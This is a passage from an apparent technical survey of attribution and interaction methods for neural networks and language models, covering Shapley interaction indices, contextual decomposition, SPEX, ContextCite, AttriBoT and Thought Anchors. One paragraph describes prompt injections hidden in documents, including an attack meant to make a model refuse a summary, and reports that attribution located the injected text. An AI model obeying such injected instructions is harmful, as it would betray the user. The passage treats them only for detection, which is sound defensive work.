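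Conservation is the main argument for many of these rules, but it is weak evidence that the scores are right. MambaLIFT's scores summed almost exactly to the difference in logits. MambaLRP's total was typically off by 31% on VMamba-T and 19% on VMamba-B, partly because these networks contain more constant terms that absorb relevance. Its rankings were still nearly as good as MambaLIFT's. Kakati and Puhan also deliberately introduced four errors into their code. One, a wrong derivative for the SiLU function, left the total intact, and only a separate comparison with the ordinary gradient revealed it.

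They then tested whether a mechanism's score predicts the effect of changing it. In one block of VMamba-T at a time, they replaced a mechanism's values with those for the reference image, kept everything else fixed, and measured how far the logit fell. With noise references, the rank correlation between the score and this drop was 0.29 for the content entering the state, −0.09 for selection, and −0.11 for memory (the influence that the state carries beyond the step where it enters). When the image and the reference were almost identical, scores and effects agreed to within 0.14%, so the disagreement comes from the size of the change, not a faulty derivative.

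No other way of dividing the credit could remove this disagreement completely, because the separate effects don't add up to the combined effect. The summed effects of replacing the content, selection and direct-connection values separately differed from the effect of replacing the whole branch by 0.54 to 0.93 logit units. In the three-event model, the actual-fraction rule gives scores of 1, 0 and 1, which add up to the output, but removing event 2, which scored 0, changes the output by 1.

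The scores for memory across the whole network also did not predict the effect of removing it. With noise references, memory received 30% of the difference in logits, but when Kakati and Puhan blocked memory in every scan, the logit rose by 29% of the difference. With blurred references, memory received 56% of the credit, but blocking it lowered the logit by only 15%. An analyst who wants to know what would happen without a mechanism therefore has to remove it and run the model.

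## Interactions between inputs

In several earlier examples, the scores of separate inputs did not add up to their joint effect. Negation is the most familiar case in text. Suppose a sentiment model gives an empty sentence a logit of 0, "good" a logit of 2, "not" a logit of 0, and "not good" a logit of −2. For "not good", occlusion gives "not" a score of −4 and "good" a score of −2, although "good" on its own is positive. The Shapley values are −2 for "not" and 0 for "good". A model that ignores "good" and treats "not" as a negative word has the same Shapley values, so these values can't show that "not" reversed the meaning of "good".

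An interaction is the part of a joint effect that the separate effects don't add up to. For two inputs $i$ and $j$, it is

$$I_{ij} = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus i}) - f(x_{\setminus j}) + f(x_{\setminus ij}),$$

where the backslash marks the inputs that a baseline replaces. For "not good", this gives −2 − 2 − 0 + 0 = −4. For the model that ignores "good", it gives 0.

In the unclipped three-event model, the interaction between events 1 and 2 is 2 − 1 − 3 + 1 = −1, because event 2 erases half of what event 1 wrote. Event 1 adds 2 to the output when event 2 is absent but only 1 when it is present, and the interaction is the difference, 1 − 2. The other two pairs have interactions of 0. The formula compares the effects of adding inputs, and comparing the effects of removing them reverses the sign. This is why the joint removal score of events 1 and 2 was 1 higher than the sum of their separate scores.

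### Averaging over the other inputs

The interaction between two inputs can depend on which other inputs are present. Suppose a review contains "dull", "boring" and "tedious", and any one of them is enough to raise the output from 0 to 1. When all three are present, "dull" and "boring" interact by 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 0, because "tedious" keeps the output at 1 even if both are removed. Without "tedious", they interact by 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. Measuring pairs only in the full sequence can therefore miss redundancy among three inputs, just as removing one input at a time misses redundancy between two.

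Interaction indices average over these contexts. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2019) does so by restoring the inputs in random orders and measuring each pair's interaction among the inputs that come before both of them. With $T$ inputs in a set $N$, the average over all orders is

$$\phi_{ij} = \frac{2}{T} \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i,j\}} \binom{T-1}{|S|}^{-1} \left[ v(S \cup \{i,j\}) - v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S \cup \{j\}) + v(S) \right].$$

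When the index covers only single inputs and pairs, an input's own score is its effect when every other input is missing. The scores for inputs and pairs then add up to the difference between the original output and the output when every input is set to its baseline.

| Score | Unclipped model | Clipped model |
|---|---|---|
| Event 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Event 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Event 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Events 1 and 2 | −1 | 0 |
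| Events 1 and 3 | 0 | −1 |
| Events 2 and 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 2 | 1 |

Unlike Shapley values, these scores distinguish the clipped model from one that adds 0.5 for event 1 and 0.5 for event 3. In that additive model, the interaction between the two events is 0 instead of −1. An input's ordinary Shapley value can be calculated from the table by adding half of each interaction it takes part in to its own score. For event 1 in the unclipped model, this gives 2 − 0.5 = 1.5.

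Other indices weight the contexts differently. For the three redundant words, the Shapley–Taylor index gives each pair −2/3 and each word 1, which add up to the correct total of 1. The older Shapley interaction index gives every context size the same total weight, so each pair scores −1/2. Adding these scores to the words' Shapley values of 1/3 gives a total of −1/2. *Faith-Shap* (2022) restores the correct total by extending KernelSHAP's regression to include a term for every group of inputs up to a chosen size, with the same weights on coalitions.

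The Shapley–Taylor index gives the most weight to contexts in which few other inputs remain. In a twenty-word sentence, over half of a pair's weight goes to contexts that keep five or fewer of the other eighteen words, so the score depends heavily on how the model handles sentence fragments. Computation is also a problem because the number of interactions grows quickly, from 190 pairs for twenty words to 4,950 pairs and about 75 million groups of five for a hundred words.

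### Splitting an LSTM's state

Analysts of text often know which words they want to examine together, and then they don't need to search every pair. Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018), in *Beyond Word Importance*, introduced contextual decomposition (CD), which scores a chosen phrase in one pass through an LSTM. At every step it splits the hidden state and the cell state into two parts:

$$h_t = \beta_t + \gamma_t, \qquad c_t = \beta_t^c + \gamma_t^c.$$

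The $\beta$ parts come from the phrase alone, and the $\gamma$ parts include everything that involves other words. At the end, CD applies the output layer's weights to $\beta_T$ to get the phrase's contribution to the logit.

The difficulty is that the LSTM's gates apply a curved function to a sum of contributions, and the function of a sum isn't the sum of the functions. CD divides the result by averaging over orders, as a Shapley value does. If $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two contributions to a tanh unit, the share of $y_1$ is

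$$L(y_1) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\tanh(y_1) - \tanh(0)\right] + \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\tanh(y_1 + y_2) - \tanh(y_2)\right].$$

Each gate and each candidate for new content then becomes a sum of shares. When the network multiplies a gate by a signal, CD multiplies out the two sums and sorts the terms. Terms that involve only the phrase, or the phrase and a bias, go into $\beta$, and terms that combine the phrase with a word outside the phrase go into $\gamma$.

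In the three-event model, CD gives event 1 a score of 2 when event 1 is the phrase, because the −1 from the erasure involves event 2 and goes into $\gamma$. Event 2 alone scores 0 because it has nothing to erase. The phrase of events 1 and 2 scores 1, and subtracting the scores of its parts gives 1 − 2 − 0 = −1, the correct interaction. Layer-wise relevance propagation with the gate rule also gave event 2 a score of 0, but it has no phrase score that would reveal the erasure.

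Murdoch and colleagues tested CD on film reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST) and on Yelp reviews of up to 40 words. In SST, people also rated the phrases within each sentence. Their LSTMs correctly classified 87.2% of the SST reviews and 95.4% of the Yelp reviews. They first correlated CD's scores for single words with the coefficients of a logistic regression, a simpler classifier that gives each word a fixed weight.

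| Method | Word scores, SST | Word scores, Yelp | Separation of phrases, SST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.61 |
| Occlusion | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.58 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| Cell decomposition | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0 |
| Contextual decomposition | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.74 |

Cell decomposition, an earlier method that divides the LSTM's output among single words, did slightly better than CD on the Yelp words, so CD's main advantage is with phrases. The last column comes from film reviews in which a phrase covering one to two thirds of the text has the opposite sentiment to the whole. It shows how well the scores separate positive from negative phrases, where 1 is complete separation. Integrated gradients scored 87% of the positive phrases as negative.

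This test suits CD because it compares each score with the sentiment of the phrase on its own. In "used to be my favorite", CD scores "favorite" as positive, while the other methods score it as neutral or negative. The other methods' scores may still be correct for what they measure. If the LSTM has learned that "used to be my favorite" is a complaint, removing "favorite" makes the predicted sentiment less negative, so a negative occlusion score is accurate.

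Murdoch and colleagues studied negation by searching the training reviews for short phrases such as "isn't a bad film" and "isn't very interesting". They subtracted the CD scores of the negation word and the words it negates from the whole phrase's score. The remainders for positive and negative negations were clearly separate, and both were among the most extreme interactions they measured. Occlusion can also produce such remainders, but its values for the two groups overlapped around zero. The LSTM had evidently learned to treat negation as an operation on other words.

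### Resampling a phrase's neighbours

CD's score for a phrase depends on the rest of the sentence, even though CD is meant to isolate what comes from the phrase alone. Suppose the phrase contributes 1 to a tanh unit. If the other words contribute 0, the phrase's share of the output is 0.76. If they contribute 3, the unit is nearly saturated and the share falls to 0.38. *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution* (Jin, Wei et al., 2019) argues that this undermines the comparison of a phrase with its parts, because the score of "good" already includes some of the effect of "not".

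Their method, sampling and occlusion (SOC), removes the phrase in many different contexts. A language model generates replacements for the words next to the phrase, and for each set of replacements $\hat{x}_\delta$ the analyst runs the classifier with and without the phrase $p$:

$$\phi(p) = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \left[ s\left(p, \hat{x}_\delta^{(k)}\right) - s\left(0_p, \hat{x}_\delta^{(k)}\right) \right].$$

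Here $s$ is the class score, $0_p$ stands for padding tokens in place of the phrase, and the words further away keep their original values. Input marginalization instead resamples the removed word and leaves its neighbours unchanged. Jin and colleagues replaced 10 neighbouring words and drew 20 samples, so each phrase took about 40 runs. A second method, sampling and contextual decomposition (SCD), applies the same resampling whenever CD divides the output of a nonlinear function.

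They tested both on two sentiment datasets and on TACRED, a dataset of relations such as one person being another's sibling. The table gives results for film reviews. Word scores are again compared with the coefficients of a linear model, and phrase scores with people's ratings of the same phrases.

| Method | LSTM, words | LSTM, phrases | BERT, words | BERT, phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.22 | 0.41 |
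| Phrase fed in alone | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.20 | 0.49 |
| Integrated gradients with SHAP | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| CD | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| SCD | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| SOC | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.66 |

Resampling made a large difference for BERT, but for the LSTM it was barely better than giving the classifier the phrase without context, which takes a single run. On Yelp reviews, the phrase-alone method had the highest correlation of these methods for the LSTM, at 0.79 compared with 0.77 for SOC. The exception for the LSTM was TACRED, where the correlation was 0.74 for SOC and 0.58 for the phrase alone.

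Feeding in a phrase alone is risky because a classifier may treat fragments differently from complete sentences. Jin and colleagues showed this by training an LSTM on film reviews and also on single words with reversed labels. This LSTM was as accurate as the original on complete reviews, but the correlation for words scored alone fell to −0.38. The correlations for SOC and SCD stayed above 0.60 because their resampled contexts still resemble reviews.

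Resampling also makes the score describe how the classifier treats a phrase across many plausible sentences, rather than in the sentence being analyzed. Jin and colleagues accept this in exchange for context independence. The sentence-specific part of the explanation comes from comparing phrases of different lengths. In a negative review, for instance, SOC identified "a breath of fresh air" as a positive phrase within a larger negative one.

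CD, SCD and SOC don't specify which words to combine. *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction* (2021), a survey, notes that they compute scores but neither detect interactions nor handle arbitrary sets of words. An analyst can choose phrases from a grammatical tree or merge neighbouring words step by step, but both approaches produce phrases, so they can't isolate two related facts in different paragraphs.

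### Second derivatives

Gradients can measure the interaction of any pair, however far apart. The second derivative $\partial^2 f / \partial x_i \partial x_j$ measures how the derivative with respect to one input changes with another input. Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, turn it into an interaction score by applying integrated gradients twice. An integrated gradients score is itself a function of the inputs, so the analyst can ask how much input $j$ contributed to the score of input $i$. The result, which they call Integrated Hessians, is

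$$\Gamma_{ij} = (x_i - b_i)(x_j - b_j) \int_0^1 \!\! \int_0^1 \alpha\beta\, \frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_i \partial x_j}\bigg|_{b + \alpha\beta(x - b)} d\alpha\, d\beta$$

for two different inputs. The main effect $\Gamma_{ii}$ is the input's integrated gradients score minus its interactions, and all the scores together add up to the difference between the output and its value at the baseline.

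In the unclipped three-event model, the second derivative with respect to $w_1$ and $r_2$ is −1 and the double integral of $\alpha\beta$ is 1/4, so

$$\Gamma_{12} = 2 \times 0.5 \times (-1) \times \tfrac{1}{4} = -0.25.$$

$\Gamma_{21}$ has the same value, so the total interaction is −0.5 instead of −1. The rest of the erasure appears in the main effects, which are 1.75 for event 1 and −0.25 for event 2. Event 2 has a negative main effect even though it has no effect when event 1 is missing. Applying integrated gradients twice splits every product between interactions and main effects, so a main effect from this method is not the effect of an input on its own.

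Second derivatives at the input miss interactions in saturated models. Janizek and colleagues describe a network that gives a high output when exactly one of two features is on. When both are on, the output and the integrated gradients scores are 0. The second derivatives at that input are also 0 because the network is saturated there. Averaging the second derivatives along the path from the baseline finds the negative interaction, since the path crosses the region where the output rises and then falls.

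Piecewise-linear models cause a different problem that averaging can't solve. A network of ReLU units consists of flat pieces joined at sharp bends, and the second derivative is 0 on every piece. The clip in the three-event model is a bend of this kind. Events 1 and 3 have a second derivative of 0 both below the clip and above it, so Integrated Hessians would report no interaction between two events that can replace each other. The remedy is to swap each ReLU for a smooth approximation,

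$$\text{SoftPlus}_\beta(z) = \frac{1}{\beta} \log\left(1 + e^{\beta z}\right),$$

without retraining the network. The constant $\beta$ here sets how sharp the bend is. Smoothing the clip slightly in the same way gives $\Gamma_{13} \approx -0.27$, because the interaction is now spread over a narrow region where the second derivative is large. More smoothing requires fewer points along the path, but it also moves the explained network further from the real one.

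Janizek and colleagues compared several methods on simulated data with 10 features and 20 pairwise interactions. They removed the interactions that each method ranked highest, retrained the network and measured how quickly the error rose. In the text, they report that Integrated Hessians did best on all five kinds of interaction. In the caption to the one result they plot, they make an exception for a sampled Shapley interaction index, which needs far more computation. They estimated that the sampled index would take 1,000 hours for 1,000 inputs with 500 features each.

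They also used Integrated Hessians to explain why one classifier handled negation better than another. DistilBERT, a small Transformer, rated "this movie was not bad" as positive, and the method found a positive interaction between "not" and "bad". A simpler convolutional network rated the sentence as negative, with negative interactions such as the one between "movie" and "bad". In a review with several negative adjectives, DistilBERT's adjectives interacted positively because they were partly redundant, so each additional one lowered the rating by less than it would have alone. None of their main experiments used a recurrent network, although the formula applies to any differentiable network.

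### Finding a few large interactions among many

A question about a long document may depend on three sentences out of a hundred, and the analyst doesn't know which three. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, find such groups by assuming that interactions are sparse, meaning that only a few are large. SPEX, short for Spectral Explainer, needs only the model's outputs. It writes the output for a coalition $S$ as a sum over every possible group of inputs $U$:

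$$v(S) = \sum_{U} (-1)^{|S \cap U|} F(U).$$

$F(U)$ is the group's Fourier coefficient, and its sign in the sum depends on whether an even or odd number of the group's members are in place. For a pair, $4F(U)$ is the four-term interaction averaged equally over all contexts. The unclipped three-event model has eight possible groups, five of which have nonzero coefficients. Among the pairs, the coefficient is −0.25 for events 1 and 2 and 0 for the other two. A hundred-sentence document has about $10^{30}$ groups, so the share of large coefficients could be very small.

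SPEX finds the large coefficients without checking every group. It first runs the model on 256 masked copies of the input, chosen so that their outputs yield 256 sums, each containing a different random portion of the coefficients. If few coefficients are large, many of these sums contain just one large coefficient. To identify the group it belongs to, SPEX repeats the runs after switching a fixed set of inputs from present to absent or the reverse. A coefficient changes sign if its group contains an odd number of the switched inputs. Several switches give a pattern of signs that identifies the group even with some errors, much as an error-correcting code recovers a message from a noisy signal. SPEX then subtracts the coefficient from every sum that contains it, which may leave another sum with only one large coefficient, and repeats the process.

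With three independent sets of sums and the settings that Kang and colleagues chose, the number of model runs is roughly

$$3 \times 2^8 \times 5 \times \log_2 T,$$

or about 26,000 for 100 inputs and 38,000 for 1,000. Multiplying the number of inputs by ten thus raises the number of runs by only half, though the total is large from the start.

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on film reviews with DistilBERT and on two question-answering datasets with Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model. They measured how well each explanation predicted the output for 10,000 new random masks:

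$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_S \left(\hat{v}(S) - v(S)\right)^2}{\sum_S \left(v(S) - \bar{v}\right)^2},$$

where $\hat{v}$ is the prediction and $\bar{v}$ is the average output. On long inputs, SPEX improved on methods that score inputs separately by up to about 20%. This measure rewards an accurate account of inputs with about half of their parts missing, which may differ from what the model does with the complete text. It also disadvantages Shapley values, whose weights favour coalitions with very few or very many inputs.

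Some of the interactions also make sense. For a question that required facts from three of 128 sentences, the strongest three-way interaction was between those three sentences. Another test changed the trolley problem so that the trolley is heading away from the people on the track, so there is no reason to pull the lever. GPT-4o mini answered incorrectly 92.1% of the time. Shapley values attributed the error to the two occurrences of "trolley", whereas SPEX found that those words combined with "pulling" and "lever" pushed the model towards the wrong answer. This suggests that the model was responding to the familiar version of the puzzle.

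### Learning the interactions with decision trees

Tens of thousands of runs are too many for a large model. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduce the number about tenfold by also assuming that interactions are hierarchical, meaning that if three words have a large joint coefficient, the pairs among them usually do too. They checked this on 20 film reviews and 20 captioned images. For each of the largest coefficients, they removed one member of the group at a time and counted how often the smaller group's coefficient was also among the largest. It was over 80% of the time on average, although they could only check interactions that SPEX had already found.

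ProxySPEX runs the model on random masks and trains gradient-boosted trees to predict the outputs. These are small decision trees trained in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. A tree splits on one input and then on another within each branch, so it builds larger interactions from smaller ones. The analyst can calculate the trees' Fourier coefficients exactly and keep the largest. About 200 coefficients matched the accuracy of the full set of trees.

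Butler and colleagues compared ProxySPEX with LASSO, a linear regression that sets most scores to zero, on four datasets with between 60 and 512 inputs per example. ProxySPEX predicted the model's outputs on masked inputs 15–25% better on average. LASSO stopped improving as the number of runs grew, as expected if the remaining error came from interactions. With the same limited number of runs, SPEX often did worse than LASSO. ProxySPEX was also better at choosing inputs whose joint removal changed the output, because it could search for the best group instead of taking the inputs with the highest individual scores.

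The trees can fail when an interaction comes without smaller ones among the same inputs. Suppose the output is 1 when an odd number of three facts are present and 0 otherwise. Each fact has no effect when averaged over the other two, so splitting on any one of them doesn't improve a tree's predictions. Butler and colleagues confirmed in simulations that the trees did poorly on sparse functions without a hierarchy. SPEX doesn't need the smaller interactions, so it is the safer choice for such functions if the analyst can run the model enough times.

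*Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026), a study of how fine-tuning changes language models, supports the assumption of sparsity. It found that the vast majority of interactions were close to zero, and it recommends SPEX and ProxySPEX as practical ways to find the rest. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) raises doubts about how much people learn from the results, arguing that researchers find logical combinations of words and phrases hard to interpret. It adds that the human annotations used for comparison are flat lists, which can confirm that a group contains relevant text but not that the model combined it in the way the interaction implies.

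*Feature-level Interaction Explanations in Multimodal Transformers* (2026) reduces the computation for models that process several kinds of data at once by sampling a Shapley interaction index only for pairs of inputs that both have high individual scores. It computes these individual scores from gradients and attention weights. It also scores each pair for redundancy, which is high when at least one input provides strong evidence and adding the other changes little. The initial selection can discard inputs that matter only in combination or that can replace each other. In the clipped three-event model, every gradient is zero, so a gradient ranking would give the analyst no reason to test events 1 and 3 as a pair.

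## Removing parts of a language model's prompt or reasoning

An analyst can subtract one classifier output from another because both are numbers, but there is no obvious way to score the difference between two text answers from a language model. After removing part of the prompt, the analyst can either measure how the probability of the original answer changes or let the model write a new answer.

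### Keeping the answer or generating a new one

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability that depends on the prompt and on the tokens so far. If $Q$ is the question, $C$ is the accompanying context and $R = (r_1, \dots, r_n)$ is the answer, then

$$\log p(R \mid C, Q) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(r_i \mid C, Q, r_1, \dots, r_{i-1}).$$

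The fixed-answer score of a passage is its occlusion score with the log-probability of the original answer as the output. The model scores the original answer instead of generating a new one, so each removal takes one forward pass and no random sampling. To measure how removing the passage affects regenerated answers, the analyst samples many answers with and without it and compares how often the model reaches each conclusion.

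The fixed-answer score measures how strongly a passage supports particular words, while regeneration shows how the passage affects what the model would say, so the two can disagree. Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question with the more probable word. If removing a passage lowers the probability of "yes" from 0.51 to 0.49, the fixed-answer score is only 0.04, but the answer changes. If the probability falls from 0.99 to 0.60, the score is 0.50, but the answer is still "yes". Removing a passage that contains the phrase "the French capital" may also make an answer with that phrase much less probable, although the model would still name Paris in other words.

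A fixed answer also gives the model information. If an answer names a musician in its first sentence and again in its second, the model can copy the name from the first. Removing the passage about the musician may then barely change the probability of the second sentence, even though the model might not have mentioned him at all without the passage.

Gradient methods need a fixed answer, because randomly choosing a token has no useful derivative. In *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026), for example, gradient × input explains a chosen quantity such as a log-probability. Gradient methods also need access to the model's internals, which commercial interfaces don't provide, as *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) points out. If an interface returns only text, the analyst has to generate new answers.

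### ContextCite

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) uses the fixed-answer measure to find the parts of a context that led a model to write a statement. These may differ from the parts that support the statement. For example, if the model misreads a sentence and makes a false claim, the misread sentence caused the claim even though no sentence supports it.

The method splits the context into $d$ sentences and then works as follows:

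1. Choose a random subset of the sentences, with every subset equally likely, and delete the rest.
2. Compute the probability $f$ that the model gives to the original statement, and convert it to log-odds, $\log \frac{f}{1-f}$.
3. Repeat this $n$ times.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the log-odds from the sentences left in place.

If $v_{kj}$ is 1 when sentence $j$ stays in place in run $k$ and 0 otherwise, the fit minimizes

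$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} \left( \log \frac{f_k}{1 - f_k} - b - \sum_{j=1}^{d} w_j v_{kj} \right)^2 + \lambda \sum_{j=1}^{d} |w_j|,$$

and the weights $w_j$ are the attribution scores. A weight of 2 means that the sentence multiplies the odds of the statement by about 7.4. Log-odds suit a linear model because they have no upper or lower limit, whereas a linear model of probabilities could predict values below 0 or above 1.

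The penalty $\lambda$ pushes most weights to zero, so the method can use fewer runs than there are sentences. In one example, Cohen-Wang and colleagues used 32 runs to explain a statement about Antarctic weather from a context of 98 sentences. An ordinary regression would have no unique solution with so little data. The penalty is reasonable if few sentences matter, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that usually only a handful of sentences changed a statement's probability by a factor of two or more when removed.

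Apart from the penalty, this method is LIME with equal weights on all coalitions, so its scores approximate Banzhaf values and, like them, handle heavily repeated facts poorly. It also leaves out the interactions that SPEX estimates.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the scores on Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, with up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets: questions about Wikipedia articles, questions that require several documents, and news summaries. They removed the one, three or five highest-scoring sentences and measured how much the statement's log-probability fell. They also removed sentences at random and checked whether the summed scores of the remaining sentences predicted the statement's probability.

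With 32 runs of the model, ContextCite matched or beat removing one sentence at a time, attention weights, gradient norms and a measure of similarity in meaning. Using 64 to 256 runs could improve its scores further. Removing one sentence at a time takes one run per sentence, or about 166 runs for the average Wikipedia article in the test. By definition, no method can beat this approach when the test removes only one sentence, so ContextCite's advantage over it must come from the other tests. Attention weights did nearly as well as ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but poorly on Phi-3-mini.

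The comparison with gradients is less informative. A gradient norm, like saliency, does not show whether a sentence raises or lowers the statement's probability. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also tried gradient × input, which did worse than the norm, but they did not include integrated gradients or LRP as baselines. The test with random removals also favours ContextCite, which is fitted to the same kind of removals. Scoring words instead of sentences made the predictions less accurate, perhaps because statements depend on many words and words depend strongly on one another.

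Attribution can also help find prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in a document. In 91 successful attacks of one type on Llama-3-8B, ContextCite gave the injected text the highest score 90 times. In one apparent miss from another test, on Phi-3-mini, the attack was meant to make the model refuse to summarize an article about a town in New York, but the highest-scoring sentence described a protester who set himself on fire. That attribution was probably correct, because the model also refused when the attack was absent.

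### Making single removals cheaper

The effect of removing a single part is easy to interpret, but measuring it for every part takes a lot of computation when the model is large and the context is long. *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) combines several ways to approximate these effects with less computation.

One way to reduce the computation is to reuse earlier calculations. Information flows only forwards in a Transformer that generates text, so if the analyst removes sentence 60, the vectors for the first 59 sentences stay the same and the model can load them from memory. This avoids about half of the computation in theory and made the calculation about 1.6 times faster in practice.

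Another way to reduce computation is to remove whole paragraphs before single sentences. Suppose a context has ten paragraphs of ten sentences each. The analyst removes each paragraph in turn, keeps only the two with the highest scores, and then removes each of their twenty sentences in turn from this shorter text. This takes ten runs on nearly the whole context and twenty on about a fifth of it, or about an eighth of the computation needed to remove each of the 100 sentences separately from the full context.

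This works if a paragraph's score is close to the sum of its sentences' scores. The correlation between the two was 0.97 for Llama 3.1 70B on questions that require several documents. It can fail when two paragraphs state the same fact, because the method may discard both. Removing one piece of text at a time would also miss the fact, so AttriBoT can approximate single removals well and still overlook important evidence.

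Replacing the model with a smaller one from the same family reduces computation the most. The small model only computes the probability of the large model's answer after each removal, so it doesn't have to write the same answer itself. Scores from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had a correlation of 0.94 with those from the 70-billion-parameter model, and scores from a 1-billion-parameter model had a correlation of 0.88. The analyst can also use the small model to choose a shortlist of sources and the large one to score them. A shortlist of ten from the 8-billion-parameter model contained 85% of the sources with unusually high scores under the large model.

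Together, these methods made attribution over 300 times faster, and about 30 times faster than generating the answer. The correlations are probably high because most of these questions have evidence that any capable model would use. A small model may be less reliable for explaining a mistake that only the large model makes.

Liu and colleagues compared AttriBoT with attention weights, gradient norms, sentence similarity and ContextCite on three question-answering datasets. For a given amount of computation, AttriBoT came closest to the large model's single-removal scores. The result shows that a gradient norm is a poor substitute for removing one source at a time, but it doesn't show which method best measures the effect of removing several together.

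### Comparisons from 2026

More recent comparisons include a wider range of gradient methods. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, tested four standard ones on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B: raw gradients, gradient × input, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT. They also tested attention weights, random scores and Value Zeroing, a perturbation method that sets a token's internal representation to zero and measures the effect. Their own method, Grad-ELLM, combines gradients with attention.

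They argue that some existing tests favour methods with high average scores. In these tests, each word keeps its embedding with a probability equal to its attribution score, and a zero vector replaces it otherwise. If $D$ is the resulting change in the probabilities of the next token, and $D_0$ is the change when zeros replace every word, the sufficiency score is

$$\max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{D}{D_0}\right).$$

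Suppose one method gives two words scores of 0.8 and 0.4, and another gives them 0.64 and 0.16. Both rank the words in the same order, but the test keeps 60% of the words on average for the first method and 40% for the second. The first method may do better only because the model receives more words.

Huang and Chan correct for this by raising each method's scores to a power that makes their averages equal. In the example, squaring 0.8 and 0.4 gives 0.64 and 0.16, so the two methods' scores become identical. After the correction, Grad-ELLM did well when the test removed high-scoring words, but no method was consistently best when the test kept them. These results don't support a general preference for either gradients or perturbations.

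The results also depend on whether the model recomputes its attention weights after a word is removed. Huang and Chan test both recomputed weights and weights fixed at their original values. Fixing the weights isolates the effect of the word's content, much as fixing the coefficients does in Mamba. Recomputing them also includes the effect of attention shifting to other words, which happens when someone actually removes a word from a prompt.

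*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) compares a raw gradient with two forms of LRP on 60 language model errors from four benchmarks, which include mathematics and programming. The test masks the highest-scoring tokens until the model no longer predicts the wrong token. This worked for all 60 errors with the LRP scores and for 58 (96.7%) with the gradient. Avoiding the wrong token doesn't guarantee a correct answer. The paper uses perturbation only to evaluate the scores, so it doesn't show whether a perturbation method would have ranked the tokens better.

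### Reasoning as information carried forward

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer. Each sentence becomes part of the input for everything that follows, so the text carries information forward, as a hidden state does in a recurrent network. An analyst can read and edit this text. A Transformer also has direct access to the original question, so its answer doesn't have to depend on the written reasoning alone.

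Deleting a sentence from a finished chain of reasoning can give a misleading score, because later sentences may already contain its consequences. Suppose a model writes "The train travels for 3 hours at 60 km/h", then "So it covers 180 km", and then answers 180. Deleting the first sentence may not change the answer, since the second still states the result. The analyst has to let the model rewrite everything after the deleted sentence to find out whether it mattered.

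Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, do this by resampling. For sentence $S_i$, they keep the earlier sentences and generate 100 continuations in which the model writes a new sentence $T_i$ in its place and carries on to a final answer. They compare these answers with those from 100 continuations that keep $S_i$. If $T_i$ means nearly the same as $S_i$, the comparison says little about $S_i$, so they use only replacements that differ enough in meaning, as measured by a separate embedding model. The importance of the sentence is

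$$\text{importance}(S_i) = \text{KL}\left( p(A' \mid T_i \not\approx S_i) \,\|\, p(A) \right),$$

where $A$ is the final answer with the sentence, $A'$ is the answer without it, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If a model reaches the correct one of two possible answers 80% of the time with a sentence and 30% without it, the importance is 0.58 nats. The measure doesn't show whether the sentence helped or hurt.

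They applied this to DeepSeek R1-Distill Qwen-14B, a model trained for reasoning, on ten mathematics problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. They used one correct and one incorrect solution for each problem, averaging 144 sentences each. Sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt, such as those beginning with "Wait", influenced the final answer more than sentences that recalled facts or performed calculations. A smaller model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, gave similar results on the same problems.

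An older test gives a different ranking. It interrupts the model after each sentence, forces it to answer at once, and measures how the answers change. Calculations ranked highest, because they supply numbers needed for an immediate answer. But if the model would have done the calculation anyway, an earlier sentence that committed it to that approach may be more important.

In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first counted four binary digits for each of the five base-16 digits, which gives 20. The correct answer is 19, because the first digit has a leading zero in binary. In sentence 13, the model switched to a plan to convert the number to decimal first, and the share of continuations with the correct answer rose sharply. Forcing an answer right after that sentence doesn't reveal this effect, because the model hasn't done the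 conversion yet.

The same continuations show how one sentence affects later ones. In a problem about counting digits in page numbers, a plan to count the 4s in the units place raised the probability of a later sentence, "Starting with the 4's", by 0.39. A sentence that added up the 4s lowered the probability of a later check by 0.22.

Bogdan and colleagues also tried a method closer to deletion, in which they left the text unchanged but stopped later tokens from attending to one sentence. They then measured how much the model's predictions changed for each later sentence. The correlation with the resampling scores averaged only 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. The two measures should differ to some extent, because blocking attention measures a sentence's direct effect on fixed text, while resampling also includes its effects through the sentences between. Blocking attention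 also gives the model an unfamiliar input.

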